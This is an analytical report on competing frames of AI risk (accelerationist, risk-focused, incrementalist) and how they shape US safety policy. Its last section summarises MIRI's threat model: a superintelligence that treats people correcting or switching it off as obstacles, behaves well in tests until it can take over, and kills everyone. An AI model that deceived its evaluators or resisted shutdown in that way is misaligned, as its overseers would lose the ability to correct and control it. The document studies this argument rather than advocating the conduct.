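# Competing Frames of AI Risk and Their Effect on Safety Policy

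## How frame analysis works, and which camps it finds in the AI debate

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), "risk" can mean human extinction, a hiring program that turns away women, a few companies with more power than governments, or a cure for cancer that arrives ten years late. Each meaning implies a different cause and different legislation. Social scientists use the word "frame" for a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who or what causes it, and what should be done. Frame analysis examines what a frame includes and what it leaves out. Sociologists developed much of the method to study protest movements. It suits the AI debate because people there often disagree about which problem a law should solve before they discuss whether the law would solve it.

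### What a frame has to do

The modern use of the word "frame" goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) takes from Goffman the idea of "schemata of interpretation", which people use to "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. For example, if a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, one reader might see a faulty product, another corporate negligence, and another a machine that nobody controls, without any of them feeling that they have chosen an interpretation.

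In 1993 Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, shifted the idea of frames from people's minds to texts. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them stand out. A text that does this can perform four functions: define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgment, and recommend a remedy. It need not perform all four, and it is often worth examining which one it omits.

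In 1988, David Snow and Robert Benford had taken a more practical approach, identifying three tasks that a movement's organisers have to do. Diagnostic framing names the problem and its cause, prognostic framing proposes a remedy, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) turns diagnosis and prognosis into questions that anyone can ask about a document: what is the problem, who or what is to blame, and what should be done? The three tasks largely overlap with Entman's list, but Entman treats moral judgment as a separate item, while Snow and Benford do the same for the call to action, which a movement needs and a newspaper article usually doesn't.

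Members of a movement who all fear the same thing can still split over the diagnosis. Activists in the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s, for example, disagreed over whether to blame runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, a general decline in morality, or one or both of the superpowers, according to Benford and Snow. Benford and Snow write that some research suggests the choice of culprit tends to narrow the remedies that look reasonable, but that this still needs testing. This narrowing is the main reason to expect frames to affect policy at all. A legislator who blames careless companies will turn to liability law, while one who blames the technology itself will ask whether anyone should be building it.

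Benford found that disarmament activists gave four reasons for taking part: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and people had a duty to act. Talking about severity and urgency left the activists themselves feeling less able to change anything, and they compensated by appealing to duty. People who warn an audience that AI may soon kill everyone presumably face the same problem.

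### Getting a frame across

A frame has no effect until it connects with what some audience already believes. Making that connection is called frame alignment. In *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986) distinguished four kinds after field research on two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood movements. All four appear in the AI debate.

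- Bridging joins two compatible frames that had no connection before. An AI safety group does this when it tells child-safety campaigners that companies rush out chatbots and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) for the same reasons.
- Amplification strengthens something the audience already believes. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, reminded readers that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19.
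- Extension widens a frame to take in the worries of possible recruits. Gage, in *AI Factions*, a guide to the political groups in the American debate, describes campaigners against the power of tech companies who use deepfakes and job losses as a way in to larger demands.
- Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Advocates attempted it when they set out to turn extinction by AI from a film plot into a topic for ministers; the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* gives the aim as moving the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public treats as respectable.

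Whether the connection holds depends on resonance, which is how well a frame fits an audience's beliefs and experience and how credible its carriers are. Benford and Snow divide resonance into credibility and salience. Audiences judge credibility by whether the advocates' words and deeds agree, whether the advocates can point to evidence in the world, and who is speaking. A frame is more salient when it touches values people hold dear, matches their daily lives, and fits stories already familiar in their culture. Peace groups, aware that the speaker matters, gave the platform to former members of the defense establishment, including Daniel Ellsberg. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers, has similar standing. The executives who give similar warnings have a consistency problem because they are racing to build the technology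 they warn about.

A frame can resonate without being true. Benford and Snow's example of evidence that convinced its audience comes from the Heaven's Gate group, whose members killed themselves believing that a spacecraft was following a comet.

Opponents of a frame try to discredit it, or the motives of the people who use it, with counterframes. The best-known counterframe in the AI debate is that talk of extinction is good for business. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, collect versions of this argument: such talk makes the product look powerful, gives executives a large say in regulation, favors rules that small competitors cannot afford, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. All of these claims could be true and the danger could still be real. Some of the critics the paper describes accept this, and ask only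 that people who warn of extinction admit who profits from the warning.

Benford and Snow complain that studies of contests between frames explain little about who wins, beyond the circular observation that the winners had the more resonant frame. To show that frames changed AI policy, researchers therefore have to measure resonance separately from the result. The older evidence is mixed. Cress and Snow studied 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities and found six combinations of conditions that led to success. A clear diagnosis or remedy recurred most persistently across the six, and no other condition appeared in more than three. By contrast, Valocchi found that the "rights" frame of the American civil rights movement beat its rivals because of who controlled funding and whom political elites listened to or repressed, and that cultural fit had little to do with it.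 Benford and Snow report both studies, and warn that a single study like Cress and Snow's cannot settle the question for movements in general.

### Beliefs, interests and coalitions

A frame differs from a belief in that it is always public. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning about extinction. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Those leaders held the belief before they used the frame. Conversely, a lobbyist can argue from a frame without believing it. Ideology differs from both because it is broader and more durable. Benford and Snow treat it as material from which people make frames, and also as a limit on which frames they can make.

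An interest is what somebody stands to gain. A chief executive might gain from a licensing rule that start-ups cannot afford to follow and also be deeply worried about the risk. The gain is a good reason to check the executive's argument more carefully, but it doesn't refute it.

Coalitions are groups that work for the same policy, whether they share beliefs or only the immediate goal. One formed against AI preemption, the use of a federal law or order to override state AI laws. Gage lists senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders among the opponents, along with Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley. Political scientists have two main ways of grouping such people. Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition approach looks for actors who share basic policy beliefs and coordinate over a long period, usually a decade or more. By that test Sanders and Bannon hardly count as allies. Maarten Hajer's discourse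 coalition approach looks for actors who repeat the same storyline, even if they have never met and understand it differently. If both men tell voters that big tech companies want to escape the law, Hajer would group them together.

The difference matters in practice because people in the AI debate often use the same word to mean different things. In Gage's glossary, "safety" refers to extinction risk among AI safety groups, to bias and discrimination among AI ethicists, and to child safety in the MAGA movement. Investors on the tech right see the word as a cover for regulatory capture, in which established companies get rules written to suit themselves. A bill with "safety" in its title can therefore attract sponsors who disagree about its purpose.

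### Coding one sentence

Coding a text means going through it phrase by phrase and noting which framing task, if any, each phrase performs. The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* is a good example to code because it is so short. Roose counted 22 words and more than 350 signers, including Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

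The sentence's opening words, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", contain its whole diagnosis. The problem is extinction, presumably of humanity, though the sentence does not specify this. The cause is "AI", with no mechanism, probability or date given. The sentence does not mention any company, government or competitive race, so it blames nobody.

The remedy is that mitigation "should be a global priority", which ranks the problem but proposes no specific measure. Someone could sign it while wanting a ban, a licensing system, more research money, or even faster development by the more careful companies. The drafters left out specific measures on purpose. Hendrycks told Roose that they had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because that would dilute the message, and that they kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about the specific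 risks and the steps to take against them.

The motive is in the last phrase, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", which in Benford's terms appeals almost entirely to severity. The word "should" adds a slight appeal to duty. Urgency is weak because there is no deadline, and the sentence contains no claim that action can work. A second coder might reasonably object that the comparison with nuclear war hints at a remedy, since governments manage nuclear weapons with treaties and inspectors. Because of such cases, careful studies have two people code the same text separately and then compare their results.

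Much of the statement's persuasive force comes from outside its single sentence. The preamble says that one purpose is to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take the severe risks seriously, and the list of signatories provides evidence of this that the sentence does not. The Center for AI Safety also filled several gaps in its press release of the same day. Hendrycks spoke of guardrails and new institutions, acknowledged misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and supplied the missing efficacy by pointing out that the world had cooperated to reduce the danger of nuclear war. Journalists therefore received a text that mentioned present harms, which the sentence signed by scientists and executives had left out. Neither the sentence nor the press release assigns blame.

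The statement's vagueness may have helped it attract signers whom an earlier, more specific letter did not. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called on AI labs to stop training their largest models for at least six months, and blamed "an out-of-control race" among developers. More than 1,000 people signed at first and over 30,000 eventually, but few came from the leading labs, as Roose noted. The chief executives did sign the one-sentence statement, which blamed no one and proposed no specific measure. Wording was not the only difference, though. The statement came after two more months of public alarm, and the Center for AI Safety had recruited differently, starting with a few prominent experts and moving from there into the labs. The contrast fits the idea that a thin frame attracts a wider group of signers, but does not prove it. The vagueness also had a drawback,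 because a legislator who asked what the signers wanted would have found no answer in the text.

### How researchers sort the camps

Coding a single text is fairly uncontroversial. Grouping texts into camps is harder, and people who have tried it disagree about how many camps there are and who is in them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three groups: people who warn of existential risk, accelerationists, and critical AI scholars. Their concept is a cousin of the frame, the "sociotechnical imaginary", which Sheila Jasanoff defined as a collectively held vision of a desirable future that technology makes attainable. They chose one manifesto-style text for each group, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and put the same questions to each under four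 headings:

- the future it promises or fears
- the social order and values behind it, including who wins and who loses
- the place of science and technology, and whether AI continues their history or breaks with it
- how far people can still steer what happens

The design makes the texts comparable, and some contrasts are sharp. For example, MIRI and Andreessen disagree about how to handle powerful systems, while DAIR treats a decision not to build one as a legitimate result. But Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is a similarity. They argue that all three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each one proposes, and that this narrows the options governments consider.

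That finding deserves some suspicion. "Disaster will follow unless we act" is roughly what anyone produces by performing the diagnostic and motivational tasks together, so a manifesto from almost any movement would show the same pattern. DAIR in particular rejects determinism, and Oldenburg and Papyshev have to infer a hidden version from its view that injustice will persist if nobody contests it. With only one text per group, they cannot separate the traits of a camp from those of manifestos in general or of a single author. Testimony, draft bills and funding applications might look quite different. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge some of these limits, calling the study a snapshot of current imaginaries and leaving to later research how policymakers come to adopt such ideas.

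Other analyses have sorted different material and found different groups. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, sorts people by vocabulary, on the theory that using the word "safety", "ethics" or "security" reveals a person's camp. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the November 2026 edition of the guide, sorts American political actors by their beliefs, funders and positions on the main disputes. *AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives its groups from recent posts by about 740 prominent Twitter accounts. Its author had an AI model summarize each account's views, then clustered the summaries.

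| Typology | Material | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Papyshev | One manifesto per group | Existential-risk proponents, accelerationists, critical AI scholars |
| *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* | Vocabulary of public statements | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors |
| Gage | Beliefs, funders and positions in US politics | Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, Pragmatists |
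| *AI discourse analyzed* | About 400,000 tweets | Pragmatic Safety Establishment, High P(doom)ers, Frontier Capability Maximizers, Open Source Democratizers, Paradigm Skeptics |

Much of the variation comes from the material studied. None of the five Twitter clusters has a name that refers to bias, surveillance or labor, which are central to Oldenburg and Papyshev's critical scholars and to the essay's reformers. The present-harm camp may be small, but more likely it posts elsewhere or the method for choosing prominent accounts missed it. Gage's list has two populist groups that no typology from 2023 would have found. She objects to coarser labels because a campaign-finance tracker that sorts political committees into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" puts two of her factions under "pro-safety", although one fears the technology and the other objects to the people who control it.

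Bristow and colleagues question the habit of dividing everyone in the AI debate into "Ethics", concerned with harms today, and "Alignment", concerned with uncontrollable AI later. They grant that these stereotypes partly reflect real disagreement, above all about how likely AI systems are to escape human control. But people also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether power in the hands of AI companies is antidemocratic, whether openly released models are dangerous, and much else. A person's answer to one question only loosely predicts their answer to another, and many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues also think the labels do damage, because when people sort themselves into exclusive groups, conflict gets worse and allies on a particular policy overlook each other.

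Their argument is right about individuals. It is weaker against a typology of frames, because frames belong to texts, and the same person can write two texts with different frames. It does mean that the choice of camps should depend on what the typology is for.

### Three camps and two further frames

To trace frames into legislation, it is useful to sort them by remedy, particularly by what their holders want done about the development of advanced AI. Every government has to take a position on this, even if only by doing nothing. There are three competing frames. Holders of the accelerationist frame see slow or obstructed progress as the main danger and want development to take priority over rules. Holders of the risk-focused frame think advanced AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction and want constraints on its development. Holders of the incrementalist frame expect AI's effects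 to arrive gradually, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity did, and want step-by-step rules and resilience.

Two other frames concern present harm and power. In the present-harm frame, the urgent problems are those happening now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. In the power frame, the problem is who owns and controls AI, more than what the technology may do by itself. Gage describes the AI Populists as the only faction defined by the question "who has power?", while every other faction starts from "what is AI?" Neither frame commits anyone to a particular speed of development. A person who worries about surveillance may want only targeted rules, or may join a campaign against new data centers alongside people who fear extinction. Treating either frame as a fourth camp on the same scale would hide the fact that people can combine it with different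 views on speed.

The typologies differ most on the third camp. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's study, it consists of critical scholars, whose concerns this report places under present harm and power. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, it consists of "warriors", who talk about China, terrorists and national security. The warriors don't fit together if camps are sorted by remedy, since the essay includes both Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was asking for regulation, and investors who were fighting it. National security is better treated as a vocabulary that several camps use.

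Incrementalists are missing from both lists of three. Their absence is odd in Oldenburg and Papyshev's case because, after criticizing the three manifestos they compare, they recommend something close to the incrementalist frame: pilot programs, continuous monitoring, and policies that governments revise as evidence comes in.

Gage's six factions map onto this scheme only roughly. The Tech Right is accelerationist, AI Safety is risk-focused, and AI Ethics and the AI Populists correspond to the present-harm and power frames. MAGA Populists have no frame of their own. They share the AI Populists' hostility to data centers and add child safety as a separate cause. The Pragmatists, who shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, are closest to the incrementalists, but the fit may be superficial. Someone can draft modest bills because they pass, while privately expecting the worst. The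 text of a bill alone doesn't show whether its drafter's incrementalism is tactical in this way or sincere.

Some people also fit more than one camp. Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement as chief executive of Anthropic, a company that builds frontier models. Gage reports that some in the safety faction regard Anthropic as hypocritical, while others regard it as their best hope.

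## The accelerationist frame

Accelerationists argue that if AI can find cures, raise wages and help democracies defend themselves, then each year of delay harms people whom faster progress would have helped. They blame regulators and cautious institutions for the delay, and they expect China to take any lead that the United States gives up. They want to build faster, under light federal rules that replace stricter state ones, and they promise that this will bring abundance at home and strength abroad.

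### Andreessen's manifesto

The best-known version of the case comes from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) starts its argument with growth rather than AI, claiming that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that societies that stop growing end up fighting over what they have. Growth, he argues, can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source.

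Andreessen wants markets to direct the technology. Following Friedrich Hayek, he argues that no central planner can collect the knowledge of what people need, because it is scattered among buyers and sellers. He also argues that markets spread the gains, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors capture about 2% of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest. He uses the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the loop that technology and markets form together, in which inventions lower prices, lower prices leave people with money for new things, and entrepreneurs invent those things. Accelerationism means deliberately speeding up this loop.

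Andreessen introduces AI only at this point, as a way to multiply intelligence, which along with energy is one of the loop's two main inputs. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so slowing it lets people die, and he calls such preventable deaths "a form of murder". If intelligence and energy both become cheap enough, he argues, prices will fall toward zero and the human population can grow to 50 billion or more. He blames bad ideas for holding this back, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which requires innovators to show that a technology is safe. He says opponents of nuclear power invented that principle, and he considers the loss of nuclear reactors perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

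Andreessen names his opponents and gives readers hope, neither of which the 2023 extinction statement does. He tells readers they already have the tools, and quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the "duty to be optimistic".

Most economists would accept the early steps of the argument, at least in outline. The argument is weakest where it moves from supporting technology in general to supporting AI at any speed. If Andreessen is right that excessive caution about reactors did great harm, then caution can be too strict, but hardly anyone would conclude that reactors need no licences. He also calls techno-optimism a "material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects both claims, and the first is hard to reconcile with his list of enemies, which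 includes socialism and bureaucracy.

### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints", and the first two are pseudonymous Twitter accounts behind effective accelerationism, or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that one of them, Beff Jezos, announced the movement in May 2022. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the reasoning.

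Jezos and bayeslord start from a hypothesis by the physicist Jeremy England that matter with a supply of energy tends to rearrange itself to capture and dissipate more energy. They extend this idea to life, intelligence and capitalism. In their account, life is good at capturing energy, intelligence helps living things find more of it, and capitalism steers resources to the companies and states that use them best. They want to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

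Accelerationists base part of their case against regulation on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They argue that regulation slows adaptation by making everyone behave more alike. They add that regulators have crude models and poor information, and face a system too chaotic to steer.

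The point about regulators' ignorance again comes from Hayek and doesn't depend on the physics. Fisher's theorem supports the accelerationist case less than it seems to. Selection improves a population by weeding out failures, so variance helps when there are many variants and the survivors can carry on. This describes start-ups fairly well but humanity poorly if an AI failure could be global, because there is only one humanity.

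Critics also object to deriving what is good from what the universe tends to do. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc* calls this the naturalistic fallacy. A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills her body to feed younger living things.

Jezos and bayeslord profess no particular allegiance to biological life, and this has caused the most alarm. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist interviewed for TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*, understands e/acc to hold that even an AI that wiped out humanity would be good, because intelligence would advance. A defender in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls such readings smears. The defender writes that Jezos doesn't expect that outcome, because a world with less consciousness would have lower value, and that the real disagreement is over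 whether to trust markets to keep AI aligned. But an outcome isn't less likely because it would be bad. The *Notes* offer only a prediction that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious ones, which would not protect humans from the conscious machines.

Probably few opponents of AI regulation believe any of this. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, argued that most critics of "doomers" simply doubt that superintelligence is coming. Andreessen seems to be one of them. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he describes AI as a computer program like any other, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Developers have since built agents that pursue goals through long tasks without being alive, which weakens the comparison. Andreessen backs the same policy as Jezos, although Jezos expects intelligence to leave biology behind and Andreessen expects machines to remain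 tools.

### From growth to a race with China

Andreessen brings up China only near the end of his June essay, where he calls a Chinese victory the "single greatest risk of AI" and proposes Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy: "We win, they lose." His October manifesto doesn't name China and mentions only "autocratic rivals". He therefore had both arguments from early on. Over the next two years, different people made these arguments, and in a different order.

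Andreessen had noticed that the China argument worked better in Washington. In July 2023, he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials who began by wanting to damage the tech companies would want them to succeed once China came up (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). In frame analysis this is bridging, since it joins deregulation to a rivalry that officials already cared about. Andreessen is an interested party, so his story is better evidence of what he thought persuasive than of what moved any official.

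Vice President JD Vance put growth first in his address to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that building power plants and chip factories, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). In its advice to the White House on the coming AI plan, a16z warned that without rules that let start-ups compete, America risked stagnating and losing its lead, particularly to China.

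The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens with the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising on AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his national security role. They still promise abundance, in the form of a simultaneous industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance, but now as the reward for winning the race.

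The policy chapters, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, join the two arguments most closely on energy. American capacity, they state, "has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out their grid". Stagnation was Andreessen's complaint too, but the yardstick is now a rival's output. The remedies are largely his:

- Agencies should find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under President Biden.
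- Data centers should get exemptions from some environmental reviews, and federal land to stand on.
- Agencies with AI money to spend should consider a state's AI rules before spending it there, a milder relative of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* notes, the Senate had defeated that summer.

The race argument also justifies measures that a pure philosophy of growth would exclude. The plan calls for a military research program on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on control, because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense. It calls for government testers to check whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks and weapons, on the reasoning that American models preview what adversaries will soon have. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA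 from suppliers that screen their customers, with enforcement replacing voluntary promises. The plan also directs the government's standards institute to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk guidelines. Overall, it keeps safety measures that serve national security and omits most of those aimed at present harms, with deepfakes as the main exception.

### The capture and panic counterframes

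Accelerationists argue that warnings about AI serve established companies or are the latest in a long line of technology panics.

Andreessen uses an economists' story about Prohibition to argue that some supporters of AI regulation are self-interested. Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers grew rich because the ban removed their legal competitors. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He expects the bootleggers to win, as he thinks they did after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress tried to rein in banks that were "too big to fail" and those banks grew larger.

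In October 2025 Sacks directed this argument at Anthropic, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

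Andreessen admits that the Baptists may be right even while the bootleggers use them. It would still be useful to know whether a company means what it says, but nobody can inspect its motives. The evidence has to come from cases where a sincere company would act differently from a self-interested one.

Timing is weak evidence that a company's warnings are sincere. The group that left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic did so, according to TechTarget, because it believed in long-term risks, and that was before ChatGPT made AI rules a live issue in Washington. But founding a company is not much of a sacrifice, and Hinton's departure from Google is better evidence of sincerity. A more telling test is who would pay for the rule a company proposes. A company seeking regulatory capture should want fixed costs that fall on every developer, because it can afford them and start-ups can't. A sincere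 company should accept rules that bind it but exempt small firms, and should keep supporting them when they delay a profitable product.

Andreessen's advice to "watch their actions, not their words" is generally right. But when people build the technology they warn about, their actions don't show whether they are hypocrites or honestly believe that careful companies should be in front.

Andreessen counts anyone who draws a salary or grant to foster AI panic as a probable bootlegger, and he treats safety research as a profession of paid "doomers". This makes his charge nearly impossible to test, because nothing a paid safety researcher does could disprove it. In notes on the essay, the critic Alan Jacobs points out that one of the linked examples is a Stanford project that found many benefits in AI as well as causes for concern. Jacobs adds that Andreessen gets richer if AI succeeds. If a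 financial interest is enough to discredit warnings about AI, it also discredits Andreessen's reassurances.

The panic counterframe relies on history. People predicted disaster from electric lighting, cars and radio, and Andreessen points to Pessimists Archive, a collection of such alarms. He concedes that a panic can inflate a legitimate concern. Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and if so, whether the archive includes them. Doctors who warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, for example, were right, and a collection of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false. Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis is the better part of this argument, because people who fear AI could supply one.

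### Who bears the costs, and whether racing helps

A common objection is that speed harms people who don't share in its gains. NonZero Newsletter discusses Andreessen's claim that fears about outsourcing in the 2000s were baseless, since by 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. But the fear was that American workers would lose jobs to China, and global totals don't show whether they did. Accelerationists reply that comparative advantage always leaves people something worth doing, even beside better machines. If so, the theory still doesn't guarantee that the work pays enough to live on. The Action Plan's signatories promise that AI will complement American workers, not replace them, yet the plan also includes retraining for people AI displaces.

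The "murder" argument has a similar gap, because it counts deaths from delay but not deaths from haste. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end all death, so that postponing it by one year would result in 60 million more deaths. In expectation, the pause would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of a catastrophe killing all eight billion people by more than 0.75 percentage points. An accelerationist can answer that the real reduction is far smaller, or that a one-year pause would turn into decades, as happened with nuclear power. Both are serious answers, but they are empirical estimates that the "murder" argument does not provide.

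Racing reduces risk only if the danger comes mainly from who has the technology. If it comes from accidents or loss of control, a race leaves less time for testing, and the leader encounters the dangerous capabilities first. Andreessen replies that AI is "math and code", so stopping it would take totalitarian policing of every computer, and that the best protection against criminals with AI is defenders with better AI. His point about defense is strong in areas like cybersecurity, where whoever is ahead can patch the holes first. For other risks, a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to slow down, and the Action Plan does not specify how far ahead America would need to be to do so.

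### Where accelerationists part company

The claim that anybody can build AI from math and code also causes disagreement among accelerationists, because export controls are based on the opposite assumption. If the United States can deny China the chips it needs, then AI depends on scarce hardware, which a government could in principle also use to restrain developers at home.

Libertarian accelerationists want the state to stay out of AI development. R Street's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the Paris speech for its vision of "permissionless innovation", in which inventors need no prior approval. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen wanted no government assistance for start-ups and no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. A few lines later he called for government, business and science to act "in concert" to beat China, which is an expensive nationalist program.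 The Action Plan is closer to the second position. It keeps the federal program that funds chip factories, though with fewer conditions, and proposes location checks on advanced chips, new controls on parts for chip-making machines, and tariffs to bring reluctant allies into line.

Companies that sell AI have less reason to choose between commercial and nationalist aims. In endorsements of the White House's AI Action Plan collected by the American Presidency Project, the chief executive of the software company Box welcomed the removal of roadblocks, and the chip designer Arm welcomed help with exports. The two aims conflict over chip sales to China. Trump had banned these sales, but in mid-July 2025, shortly before the plan came out, he pledged to let Nvidia and AMD sell advanced chips there, according to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*.

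a16z has also changed what it asks of the law. In June 2023 Andreessen saw no need for new laws, since hacking, theft and terrorism are already crimes. The firm has since asked Congress for a federal framework, in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, and rejects the choice between innovation and safety as a false one. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* would give the federal government charge of rules on how developers design and build models, because a patchwork of state laws could "cripple Little Tech", its name for start-ups. But Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, speaking for the same firm, want rules on harmful use and not on model development. A Congress that followed all this advice would take model development away from the states and then leave it largely alone.

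On open models, a16z has its own version of the China argument. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026) blames the Biden administration for keeping American models closed while Chinese developers released theirs and won users around the world. Its proposed remedy is to publish more American models for anyone to download, but the Chinese laboratories that export controls are meant to hold back could download them too.

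## The risk-focused frame

People who hold the risk-focused frame think AI companies are building systems they cannot reliably control, and that competition stops any one company from slowing down long enough to learn how. Their proposals for ensuring human survival range from binding safety tests to a complete halt. Many share the accelerationists' hopes for medicine and growth, but doubt that anyone will survive to benefit if developers continue as they are.

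Some of the evidence comes from the developers. In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because its training methods depend on humans who can judge the AI's work. Ten months later, amid mass resignations, it disbanded the team it had set up to solve this problem. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 manifesto, cites both events. The problem remains unsolved, and in November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, gave no current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

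The risk-focused case for acting early doesn't require certainty that AI will cause extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, raises the question of what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10%. With most hazards, a country can wait for accidents and write rules afterward, but that approach fails when the first accident could cause extinction.

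### The argument of "The Problem"

MIRI, a nonprofit that has studied the control of superintelligence for two decades, makes its case in five steps.

1. AI won't stop at the human level. Computers that match people at a task usually go on to beat them, often quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days. Engineers can add processors to a computer, while the width of the birth canal limits the human brain. AI that helps design its successors could speed things up further.
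2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. This requires no feelings. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it replans around every obstacle an opponent creates. Long, difficult projects take the same persistence, so companies that sell AI for such work will build it in. For a system like that, people who try to correct it or switch it off are also obstacles.
3. The goals will probably be the wrong ones. Engineers don't write a neural network's goals. They adjust the network until its behavior scores well, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal, and inner alignment that of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers the second more basic. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and got creatures that love junk food. Tests can't settle the matter, because a capable system with bad goals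 would behave well until it had a real chance to take over.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and fewer rivals, and people depend on resources that the AI could use. MIRI rejects the accelerationists' appeal to comparative advantage, pointing out that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.
5. Governments can still prevent this. They should first create an "off switch", which means tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites, and agreeing on who can order a shutdown. They should then ban superintelligence worldwide until researchers can align it, which could take generations.

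MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response at "upward of 90%". Reaching 90% through the first four steps requires an average probability of about 97% per step, given the earlier ones. At 80% per step, the result is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. MIRI could answer that the steps aren't separate hurdles, since it thinks many different routes lead to extinction. But even someone who estimates 6% may want strict laws, so MIRI's confidence matters less to the case for regulation than to the case for a ban.

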